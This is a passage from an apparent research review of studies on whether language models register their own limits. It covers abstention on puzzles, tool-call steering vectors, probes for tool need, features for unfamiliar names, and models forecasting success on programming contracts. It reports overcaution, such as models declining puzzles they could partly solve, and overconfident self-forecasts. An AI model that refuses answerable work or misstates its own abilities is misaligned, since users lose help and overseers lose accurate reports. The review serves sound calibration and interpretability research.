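There is also reason to doubt how many of these puzzles the models could have solved. In the fifth setting, the researchers told the models to pay more attention and assured them that reasoning could settle the question. The models then got 66.1% right, when guessing would give 50%. If they either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 2 × 0.661 − 1 = 32% of the answers. The first two settings suggest a lower figure. If accuracy on the puzzles they did not decline was the same in both settings, they had originally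 solved

(79.4 − 59.5) / 34.5 ≈ 58%

of the puzzles they later declined. By contrast, they got 59.5/65.5, or about 91%, of the puzzles they answered right. The models were therefore declining puzzles on which they did only somewhat better than chance. Ling and colleagues call GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty, because it chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of puzzles. But when it had to choose True or False on those puzzles, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

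This selectivity does not show that the models used their own confidence. They answered "Unknown" more often on puzzles with longer proofs, so they may have been responding to general difficulty. They also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so even a well-founded abstention would resemble recognition compensation more than foresight.

The claim about a late override has the least support. On the puzzles that the models declined, the classifier found the right answer in 40.6% of the written reasoning, the opposite answer in 37.4% and neither in the rest. Chance could easily produce a split that close to even. Ling and colleagues also inferred that the right answer survives in the middle layers from the late rise of "Unknown" and the models' success when they had to choose, but did not read "True" or "False" out of those layers. They acknowledge both points in an appendix.

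The evidence about training is stronger. Adding an "Unknown" option increased the log-odds of that answer in the last eight layers of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, by an average of 13.9 in the version with supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. The increase was 4.7 in the base model, which had no such tuning, and 0.6 in a version that had only reinforcement learning after its basic training. In Google's Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning increased abstention in the two smallest models but made little difference at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The difference shrank because the larger tuned models abstained less than the small ones, while the larger untuned models abstained more.

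Ling and colleagues suggest that training gives the same reward for declining an unanswerable question as for giving up on a hard one, so the model learns to decline or give up whenever the reasoning gets difficult. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' behaviour rather than from the training examples. They also report that a partner company ran the commercial models on its own hardware, where they performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to those versions.

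### How one verb changes a tool call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced the effect of a cue inside a network. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. When this model starts a reply with a tool call, it first produces a special marker that opens the call, so the researchers could read the decision from the first piece of output, before the model wrote out any reasoning.

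The researchers first looked for a small change in the prompt that would change whether the model called a tool. Each prompt contained a programming task and described a tool for writing files. One version used an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write), and the other an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). "Save the function body in solve.py" led to a tool call, while "Explore the function body in solve.py" led to ordinary text, although the rest of the prompt was the same. They collected 500 such pairs, using 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

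The researchers then used *patching*. They ran the model on both prompts in a pair, copied the activations at one layer and position from the "save" run into the "explore" run, and let the model continue. If it then called the tool, the copied activations were enough to change the decision. This worked at the position of the verb in early layers and, in later layers, at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its first output. Copying the activations there at layer 24 produced a tool call in every test pair.

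Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference between the two runs at that point over the 300 training pairs to get what they call the tool-call vector. Adding it at layer 24 raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on execution prompts from 100% to 0%. In a control experiment on other pairs, adding a random vector of the same size made the model call the tool on 18.7% of analysis prompts, and subtracting one stopped 2.3% of calls on execution prompts.

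To find the source of the tendency to call the tool, they removed parts of the scaffold, which consisted of role instructions, a description of the tool, and a format template showing how to write a call. They measured the probability of a call with analysis verbs and with neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process".

| Parts of the scaffold in the prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
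| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The last row fits the cue view especially well. Given a programming task and a template for writing tool calls, the model almost always began a call even though the prompt described no tool. It made no calls in response to greetings, empty messages or unrelated questions, so the template does not trigger calls in every context. But for programming tasks, the template created a strong tendency to call, which the analysis verbs suppressed. Gong and colleagues found features in layers 20 to 23 that were more active with analysis verbs and pushed against the tool-call vector. Removing the effect of five of them, out of 655,360, raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Removing random features from the same layers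 gave a rate of 2.5%.

The vector also worked outside programming. After the researchers adjusted its length, it switched calls to web search, database and email tools on and off in every test pair. They also used it unadjusted in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with long histories and 16 to 43 tools. Adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. Random vectors had almost no effect. In six other models, each with its own vector, adding the vector turned 7.5% to 92.0% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 61.3% to 97.0% of calls.

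The perfect results on the original prompts come from selected pairs, since Gong and colleagues kept only those in which the verb flipped the decision. These pairs were suitable for studying the mechanism, but they can't be used to estimate how often a single verb decides a tool call in normal use. The verb's effect also depended on the tool. When the researchers replaced the file-writing tool with one for submitting reviews, the call rate for "Review" rose from 4% to 100%, and the rate for "Write" fell from 100% to 34%. The model was responding to whether the request suited the tool, which is reasonable because someone who asks for a discussion of some code probably doesn't want a new file.

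These experiments also did not vary how well the model could do the task without the tool, so they cannot show whether the risk of a wrong answer affects calls to a calculator or search engine. Finding the vector doesn't rule this out, because an estimate of confidence could affect tool calls through the same vector. The results do show that a model can make a decision before any visible attempt at the task without predicting that it would fail.

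Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, come closer to testing the role of ability. They gave Qwen3-4B factual questions about obscure subjects and an optional search tool. The model answered only 29% correctly and almost never searched. Its initial tendency to call a tool was nearly the same for popular and obscure subjects, as the cue view predicts.

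How often models called tools by default also varied widely. Across five models with the same tools and questions, the call rate ranged from 7% for Qwen3-4B to 83% for a 30-billion-parameter model in the same family. Yet the larger model also had the highest accuracy on the factual questions without searching, at 34%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Names are a better test of what a model responds to, because a name the model knows can look like one it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once.

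Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and another to the invented title *20 Angry Men*. The titles look almost the same, so the difference probably reflects what the model learned about films rather than the titles' wording.

These features also affected refusals. On questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had previously refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

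Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to decline questions by default. Features that promote a "can't answer" response become active whenever a user sends a message, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar names and topics, suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, this suppression lets the model answer "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport.

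The same mechanism can produce confident errors about half-familiar names. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. In Karpathy's case, some of the model's "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline. Recognising a person is useful evidence that the model knows something about them, but not that it knows the particular fact in question.

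This explanation is incomplete. Clear effects appeared only when the features were changed far beyond their normal activity. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

The default may also differ between models and types of question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found that components favouring an answer act in earlier layers, while those favouring abstention act later and are often too weak to override them. The unanswerable questions in the study either had no definite answer or lacked information needed to answer them. These are mostly task gaps, so the results do not contradict the findings about names, but they make it unsafe to assume that every model declines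 by default.

### A policy's origin and its input

Declining to discuss an unfamiliar person is a trained response to a kind of prompt. But whether a name is unfamiliar depends on what the model has learned, so it cannot be determined from the prompt alone. How a model acquired a policy is therefore a separate question from what the policy responds to.

The manufacturer of a smoke alarm decides how much smoke will set it off, but the alarm still responds to smoke in the room. Similarly, a therapist might teach the man with the stroke to write a list before every trip, or whenever he expects to forget something. Both habits come from the therapist, but the second depends on the man's own judgement of his memory that day. Crosson and colleagues classify compensation by its trigger, so the second habit would count as anticipatory even though someone else taught it.

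Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happened in Gemma 2. Its chat training included examples that encouraged it to decline some questions, but the features that affected refusals came from autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet had chat training. Chat training apparently linked declining to a recognition signal that the base model already had. So the fact that the model was trained to decline doesn't show that its refusals are unrelated to what it knows.

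In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls a model's description of itself *grounded* only if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different description. By contrast, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, simply because training taught it to. The same test can apply to decisions. If a refusal depends on a lack of knowledge, giving the model that knowledge should stop it from refusing the same question.

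Lindsey also sets a stronger requirement, that the model internally represent the state as a fact about itself. The name features might not meet it, because a feature that indicates an unfamiliar name can cause a refusal without representing that the model is likely to be wrong.

Models can also differ in whether they use such a signal. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that models often declined when asked about groups of little-known people and almost never when asked about famous ones. But some models declined frequently, while others always produced a confident biography. The models that always answered may also have a signal for unfamiliar names, since always answering would hide it.

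By default, Qwen3-4B's tendency to call a tool ignored how popular a question's subject was. Chen and colleagues steered the model towards calling tools, using the same direction on every question. The additional searches were mainly for less popular subjects, which the model was less likely to know about. Because the steering didn't vary, this selectivity must have come from something else in the network, where information related to popularity was evidently available.

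Accuracy rose from 29% to 56% with steering and a working search engine. The model was then making about 1.1 searches per question, so most of the gain probably came from searching more rather than from choosing well when to search. Popularity is also a rough guide to what a model knows, and the model may be responding to how obscure a name looks rather than to whether it knows the answer.

A more direct test would change a model's knowledge while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could teach the model facts about one group of unfamiliar people, and repeatedly show it the names of a second group without useful facts. If declining depends only on the wording of the question, neither change should affect how often the model declines. If declining depends on whether the name is familiar, the model should start answering questions about both groups and make confident errors about the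 second. If it depends on whether the model has learned the answer, the model should start answering only about the first group.

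## The view that models register their limits but do not act on them

Suppose the man with the stroke expects to forget half his shopping but leaves without a list anyway. He has anticipatory awareness but does not compensate. A third view holds that language models are often in this position. Their activations contain information about whether they will fail, but their decisions do not reflect it. If so, better self-assessment would help little by itself, and developers should look for ways to make models use the information they already have.

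Researchers have developed this view most fully for tool calls, where a model can make two kinds of error. It can attempt a task alone when it needs a tool, or call a tool when it doesn't need one. A general tendency towards caution or boldness reduces one error but increases the other, so a model can avoid both only by recognising which tasks need a tool.

### Defining need separately for each model

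Whether a task requires a tool depends on the model. A large model may multiply two three-digit numbers reliably while a small one cannot, so a benchmark with a single label for each question would misjudge one of them. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore run each model ten times on each question without tools, with some randomness in its output. They count a tool as necessary for that model if any of the ten answers is wrong.

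They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The arithmetic ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 single digits. They then gave the models a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether each model called it. Qwen3-8B had these results on arithmetic:

| | Called the calculator | Did not call it | Total |
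|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator necessary | 438 | 140 | 578 |
| Calculator unnecessary | 1,526 | 1,896 | 3,422 |

Qwen3-8B's need and action did not match on about 41.7% of the 4,000 problems. It failed to call the calculator on 140 problems where it needed one and called it on 1,526 where it did not. These are call rates of 76% when it needed the calculator and 45% when it did not, so it was somewhat selective but called far too often. Across the four models, the mismatch ranged from 30.8% to 41.8% on TruthfulQA and from 26.5% (Qwen3-4B) to 54.0% (Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta) on arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of the rest.

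These mismatch rates are worse than they may look, because in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, never calling a tool would have given a lower rate. A model that never called a tool would have a mismatch only on the questions where it needed one, which for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic is 14.5% of them. It would also have given more wrong answers, but the measure counts an unnecessary call as heavily as a missed one.

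Counting a tool as necessary after one failure in ten runs is also strict. A model that is right 90% of the time has only a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of getting all ten runs right, so Cheng and colleagues would usually count a tool as necessary for it. Under the scoring rule, if a wrong answer loses one point and using a perfect calculator loses 0.3, the model should answer unaided whenever its chance of being right is above 0.85. At 90%, answering unaided would be the better choice, but the test would record it as a mismatch about two times in three. More runs make the criterion stricter still. On arithmetic, the average share of problems counted as requiring a tool rose from 26.2% with five runs to 34.7% with fifteen.

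This matters most for the two Llama models on arithmetic, whose mismatches were mainly missed calls. It matters little for Qwen3-8B, because most of its mismatches were calls on problems it had solved ten times out of ten.

### Probes for need and for action

Cheng and colleagues then trained two kinds of probe on activations recorded while the models read the question, before they produced any output. Need probes predict whether the model needs a tool, and action probes predict whether it will call one. The action probes worked well in most layers. The need probes worked well across many layers on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA.

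Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, so the researchers could compare the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In some middle layers the directions partly agreed, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token of the prompt, which determine the model's first output, they were nearly at right angles. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with final cosines of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues think this is why information about need fails to reach the decision.

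This finding may only reflect the mismatch between need and action. In the arithmetic counts, the two correlate at just 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and −0.07 for Llama-3.2-3B. Probes trained to predict two nearly unrelated things will tend to find nearly unrelated directions, whatever causes the mismatch.

To find where errors arose, the researchers treated the need probe's output at the last token and layer as the model's own recognition of its need. If the probe was wrong and the model acted in line with it, they attributed the error to recognition. If the probe was right and the model did the opposite, they attributed the error to the step from recognition to action. Most errors in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were of this second kind, and many occurred where the probe was nearly certain.

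But any good predictor of need would give this result, even one outside the model. Suppose a person guesses from the length of each arithmetic problem whether Qwen3-8B will need a calculator, and is right 90% of the time. The model's actions mismatch its needs on 42% of problems. Even if all the person's errors fell on those problems, the person would still be right on at least three quarters of them (32 of the 42 percentage points). The same analysis would then attribute at least that share of the model's errors to the step between recognition and action, even though the person, rather than the model, recognized the need. The finding supports the view only if the model itself can use the information that the probe reads.

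### Letting the probe decide

If the probe is accurate, it can at least make the decision for the model. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise. This greatly reduced the mismatch on questions they had not used for training. The last column of this table gives the rate for never calling a tool, calculated from the full datasets.

| Model and questions | Model's own choices | Following the probe | Never calling |
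|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic. The Llama result on arithmetic is more impressive because the probe had to identify which problems required a calculator call. These figures measure agreement with the need labels, not the number of correct answers.

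The models themselves were much worse at reporting whether they needed a tool. When Cheng and colleagues first asked them whether one was necessary, their yes-or-no answers had a correlation of at most 0.23 with measured need, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed between 18% and 49% of the models' decisions about whether to call a tool, depending on the model and dataset.

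### When2Tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case with a wider range of tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their benchmark, When2Tool, covers three reasons a model may need a tool. A calculation may be too large to do reliably, such as arithmetic with trillions rather than 20 + 20. The model may lack a fact, such as the year of an invented event rather than the year of the moon landing. Or a procedure may have too many steps to follow accurately, such as a program that repeats a calculation twenty times. Each category has easy, medium and hard tasks.

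The researchers tested six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. By default, the models used tools heavily even on easy tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B made 864. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed this. Telling them that tools were expensive cut calls by 0.46 per task on average but also lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell nearly three times as much per call saved on hard tasks as on easy ones, so the models were giving up many calls they needed.

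Asking the models to reason about their need before acting did not solve the problem. It helped Qwen3-14B drop calls on easy tasks with a smaller loss of accuracy, but the loss on hard tasks remained large. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. The Llama models often described a plan to call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. This is a failure to act, but it looks more like trouble with the format of a tool call than disregard for a known limit.

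Sun and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether each model would fail without tools. They counted a model as needing tools if it failed a single attempt without them, which is a looser criterion than Cheng and colleagues used. The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models and at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But each level contains fifteen types of single-step task, and the probe could have learned to recognise which types usually cause failure.

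The researchers used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. The reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool" if the probe predicted success, and "I need to use a tool for this question" if it predicted failure. On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The change in accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 79.5% to 69.7% and Llama-3.3-70B rising from 83.1% to 88.3%. The sentence also had little effect on how often the larger Llama model used tools, as it made between 2,804 and 2,976 calls whatever threshold the researchers set.

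A comparison using Qwen3-4B offers better support for the view. Sun and colleagues kept the opening sentences but changed the signal used to choose between them. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the model's answer to a question about its own ability, and 85.6% with the probability that the model would begin its reply with a tool call. The probe evidently detected information in the activations about whether a call was needed, and this information had little influence on the model's own tendency to make one, which is what that probability measures.

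### Why models call tools they do not need

A model might have accurate information about its chances of success and still call a tool every time, because its training never penalized tool calls. Under the scoring rule, if there is no penalty for calling a tool, doing so is better than answering unaided whenever it raises the chance of success, even from 0.98 to 0.99. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive the same result and argue that common training methods create this situation by rewarding only the final answer.

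They tested the explanation by training models on mathematics problems with a code interpreter as the tool. When they rewarded only correct answers, the number of tool calls by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem during training. They then continued training with a deduction of 0.05 points for each call in a correct solution. In the final evaluation, the model made an average of 1.7 calls, compared with 5.1 without the deduction, and its accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower. The small deduction removed most of the calls, which suggests that many of them reflected what training had rewarded. On this explanation, the model is following a policy that suited its training but wastes money in use, and the unnecessary calls are not evidence of a broken link between recognition and action.

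Zeng and colleagues propose a second cause: models underestimate what they can do alone. To measure success rates precisely, they ran models on each problem 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems that it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, and in general models did not make fewer calls as their success rates rose. This explanation seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who hold that models already have the information. Counting calls cannot settle the disagreement, because a model that misjudges its chances would make the same unnecessary calls as one that ignores an accurate estimate.

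Free calls cannot be the whole explanation either, because tools sometimes made results worse. On the primary-school mathematics problems that Gemini 3 Pro solved in at least half of its unaided attempts, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it had a tool. Calling a tool that lowers the chance of success is a mistake even when the call is free. Gemini called the tool almost as often on these problems (0.86 calls per problem) as on harder ones (0.88). GPT-5.2 made far fewer calls, at 0.10 and 0.20 per problem respectively.

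### Detecting an invented name without refusing

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied abstention in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real things and invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly from the fifth layer onwards, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

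The researchers compared directions that detect an invented name with a direction that promotes refusal. They built the refusal direction from the model's output weights for words such as "No" and "cannot". One detection direction, also built from output weights, was at about 83° to the refusal direction. Another, calculated from the difference in activations between invented and real names, was also nearly at right angles to it. Steering the model along this second direction made it refuse less often. In a separate check on a late layer, removing the detection signal from the activations for "Norlandia" left the model's next word essentially unchanged.

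Galeone and colleagues then rotated the first detection direction 15° towards refusal and used it to steer the model. On a new set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because on an earlier set of twenty invented names the original direction had already raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the rotated one raised them to 90%. The original direction makes openings such as "Unfortunately" more likely, so it was already partly a direction for cautious replies.

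The study also gives a reason to distrust explanations based on angles. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented name, although its detection and refusal directions were about 78° apart. In Gemma, the two detection directions were about 83° apart, even though both separated invented from real names almost perfectly. Many different directions can carry the same information, so a right angle between one of them and an action does not show that the information fails to influence the action. The same applies to the right angles Cheng and colleagues found between need and tool calls.

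### Whose information does a probe find?

Probes show what a researcher can work out from a model's activations, which leaves open whether the model registers its own limits. Some of that information may only describe the question. Similarly, a neurologist might predict from a brain scan which patients will forget their shopping, but the scan would not show that those patients expect to forget it.

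Arithmetic is especially open to this objection because the length of the numbers and the count of operations are visible in the problem, and both predict failure. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why need was easier to read on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA, where a hard question looks much like an easy one. They did not compare their probes with a classifier that saw only the text. Sun and colleagues made a partial comparison by training another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Using this difficulty probe to choose Qwen3-4B's opening sentence gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, against 84.8% with 0.46 calls for the probe trained on need. They acknowledge that visible signs of difficulty could still be the source of their result.

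Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. They used a small language model with 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier to make the prediction from these numbers, without using Llama's activations. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

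On one of these, ParaRel, a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89 and the text classifier scored 0.83. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subjects that had not appeared in training, the probe's score fell to 0.70 and the classifier's to 0.58. The probe's lead doubled from 0.06 to 0.12, but it was much less reliable than its first score suggested.

The gap between the two scores probably understates what is specific to Llama. The text classifier learned from Llama's right and wrong answers, so it could learn that Llama is weak in, say, history. A model that searched more often on history questions because it was weak in history would be acting on its own limits, but subtracting one score from the other attributes that whole pattern to the questions.

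Activations can also contain information beyond the wording of a request without revealing anything about the model's limits. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a request requires each of three things: outside information, processing such as arithmetic, and a change in the world such as a booking. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers that saw only the text. The gap widened when the wording was misleading, as in a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gave the figure the user wanted. But these labels describe the task. A booking requires outside action whichever model receives the request, so a probe can predict the labels perfectly without detecting any weakness in the model.

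### From steering to use

Finding information specific to a model would still not show that the model uses it. Removing features from a probe's input does not show this either. Tatsat and Shater (2026) did this with probes for tool need in *Beyond the Black Box*, and they point out that it shows which features the probe relies on, not what causes the model's own tool calls.

Steering goes further because it changes what the model does, but it can push activations to values that no ordinary question would produce. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested for this problem with the features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2. Strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised abstention on unfamiliar names from 33% to 79%, which confirmed the earlier result. But when they set the feature near the top of its natural range, abstention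 rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. The feature can cause abstention when forced high enough, but there is little evidence that it normally does.

They also paired questions about known names with questions about unknown names and swapped the feature's value between them. If the feature normally drives abstention, putting the value from an unknown name into a question about a known one should make the model abstain. The swap reproduced just 12% of the usual difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, again too little to distinguish from no effect.

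A broader direction, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names, gave stronger results. Llama 3.1 8B abstained about 45 percentage points more often for unknown names than for known ones. Putting the value along this direction from an unknown name into a question about a known one reproduced 89% of this difference. The reverse exchange removed only 7% of it, perhaps because other parts of the network carried the same information. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 27% and 61%. Information about familiarity therefore affects abstention at its ordinary strength, and Llama, at least, does not fit the view that models register unfamiliar names but do not act on them.

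The evidence for tool calls is less advanced. Cheng and colleagues steered along the action probe's direction and reversed between 66% and 100% of the mismatched decisions, much as Gong and colleagues had done with their tool-call vector. They did not steer along the need probe's direction because, they say, no output shows what a model has internally recognised. They acknowledge that the need probe's link to the model's behaviour remains a correlation.

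Che and Li's method suggests a way round this. Researchers could take the need probe's value from a problem a model cannot solve alone and put it into a similar problem the model can solve. If the model then called the calculator more often, the information would have some effect on its decisions, and the mismatch would mean that other influences usually outweigh it. If the rate of calls stayed the same, that could equally mean that the information never reaches the decision or that the probe reads only the problem's difficulty. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find something else the model does differently when the value changes, such as checking its working or giving a less confident answer.

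## Can models foresee failure before they start?

An AI agent that expects to fail at a task can hand it over before spending an hour on it or changing any files. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on what models expect before, during and after programming tasks.

### Forecasts made before the attempt

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Barkan and colleagues showed a model each task and asked it to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt. They told it not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. In a separate run, they had the model write the program and checked whether it worked.

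The models came from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama families, and all of them overestimated their success rates. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they could not. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at making this distinction, but the other two families showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues had no results from people on these tasks, but they cite an earlier study in which language models predicted their success on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better.

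Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked newer models for the same kind of forecast. The tasks required typing commands into a terminal, for example to configure a server. Each model gave its estimate after seeing only the task description. They ran each model 32 times on every task so they could compare its estimate with a success rate rather than a single outcome. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

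Two of these tasks illustrate the difference between knowing one's own limits and recognising a hard task. On the first, GLM-5.2 rightly predicted a high chance of success (96%) and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B rightly predicted a low chance (18%) and succeeded once. On the second, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

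On the easier benchmark, even GLM-5.2's forecasts were less accurate than predicting its overall success rate for every task would have been. Its forecasts had a Brier score (average squared error, where 0 is perfect) of 0.21. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts, so a constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored at most 0.728 × 0.272 ≈ 0.20.

The gap between forecast and actual success can be much larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that turned out to be unclear, badly stated or already solved. The model's forecasts for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, which implied that it would settle about 54. It settled nine,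 which is still an impressive result.

Letting the model choose the problems probably widened this gap, because even if its estimates were right on average but erratic, those above 50% would include more overestimates than underestimates. The forecasts still carried some information, since the model settled 6 of the 26 conjectures it rated at 70% or higher and 3 of the 61 it rated lower, and the AUROC was 0.71. But there were only nine successes, so the standard error of that AUROC is about 0.10, and five of the nine came from two groups of closely linked problems.

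### Nine contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. An accepted contract paid $1 if the program worked and cost $1 if it didn't, and a declined contract paid nothing. With these stakes, the scoring rule favors accepting when the chance of success is above 50%. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it was shown the result before the next offer. In the Delegate Game, by contrast, models had feedback only on their teammate.

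Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences. The researchers ran one trial of each sequence, so exactly half the contracts at every position were solvable.

Given 100 such contracts, half of them solvable, an overconfident model that discriminates a little might assign a 90% chance of success to 30 of the solvable contracts and 20 of the unsolvable ones, and 70% to the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.6. It would solve 60% of the contracts it rated at 90% and 40% of those it rated at 70%.

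| Policy | Accepted | Solved | Failed | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Perfect foresight | 50 | 50 | 0 | $50 |
| Overconfident model, accepting above 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| Same model, accepting only at 90% | 50 | 30 | 20 | $10 |
| Accept half at random | 50 | 25 | 25 | $0 |

The overconfident model accepts everything because both of its estimates are above 50%. It expects to solve 80 contracts and earn $60, but earns nothing. Raising its cut-off brings in $10 without any improvement in its estimates. In general, the average profit per contract offered is

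½(*h* − *f*),

where *h* is the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and *f* is the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts everything has *h* = *f* = 1, which wastes whatever ability it has to tell the two apart.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 behaved much like the model in the example. By the fifth contract it had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. It lowered its stated chances of success only somewhat, and its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

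Accepting half the contracts at random earns nothing, so Sonnet 3.5 must have had some ability to recognise the harder tasks. Over the nine contracts it became cautious enough to use that ability, but the ability stayed about the same. The instructions also encouraged caution by telling every model to decline contracts it was not confident about and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 had the same instructions and the same kind of feedback but did not become more careful.

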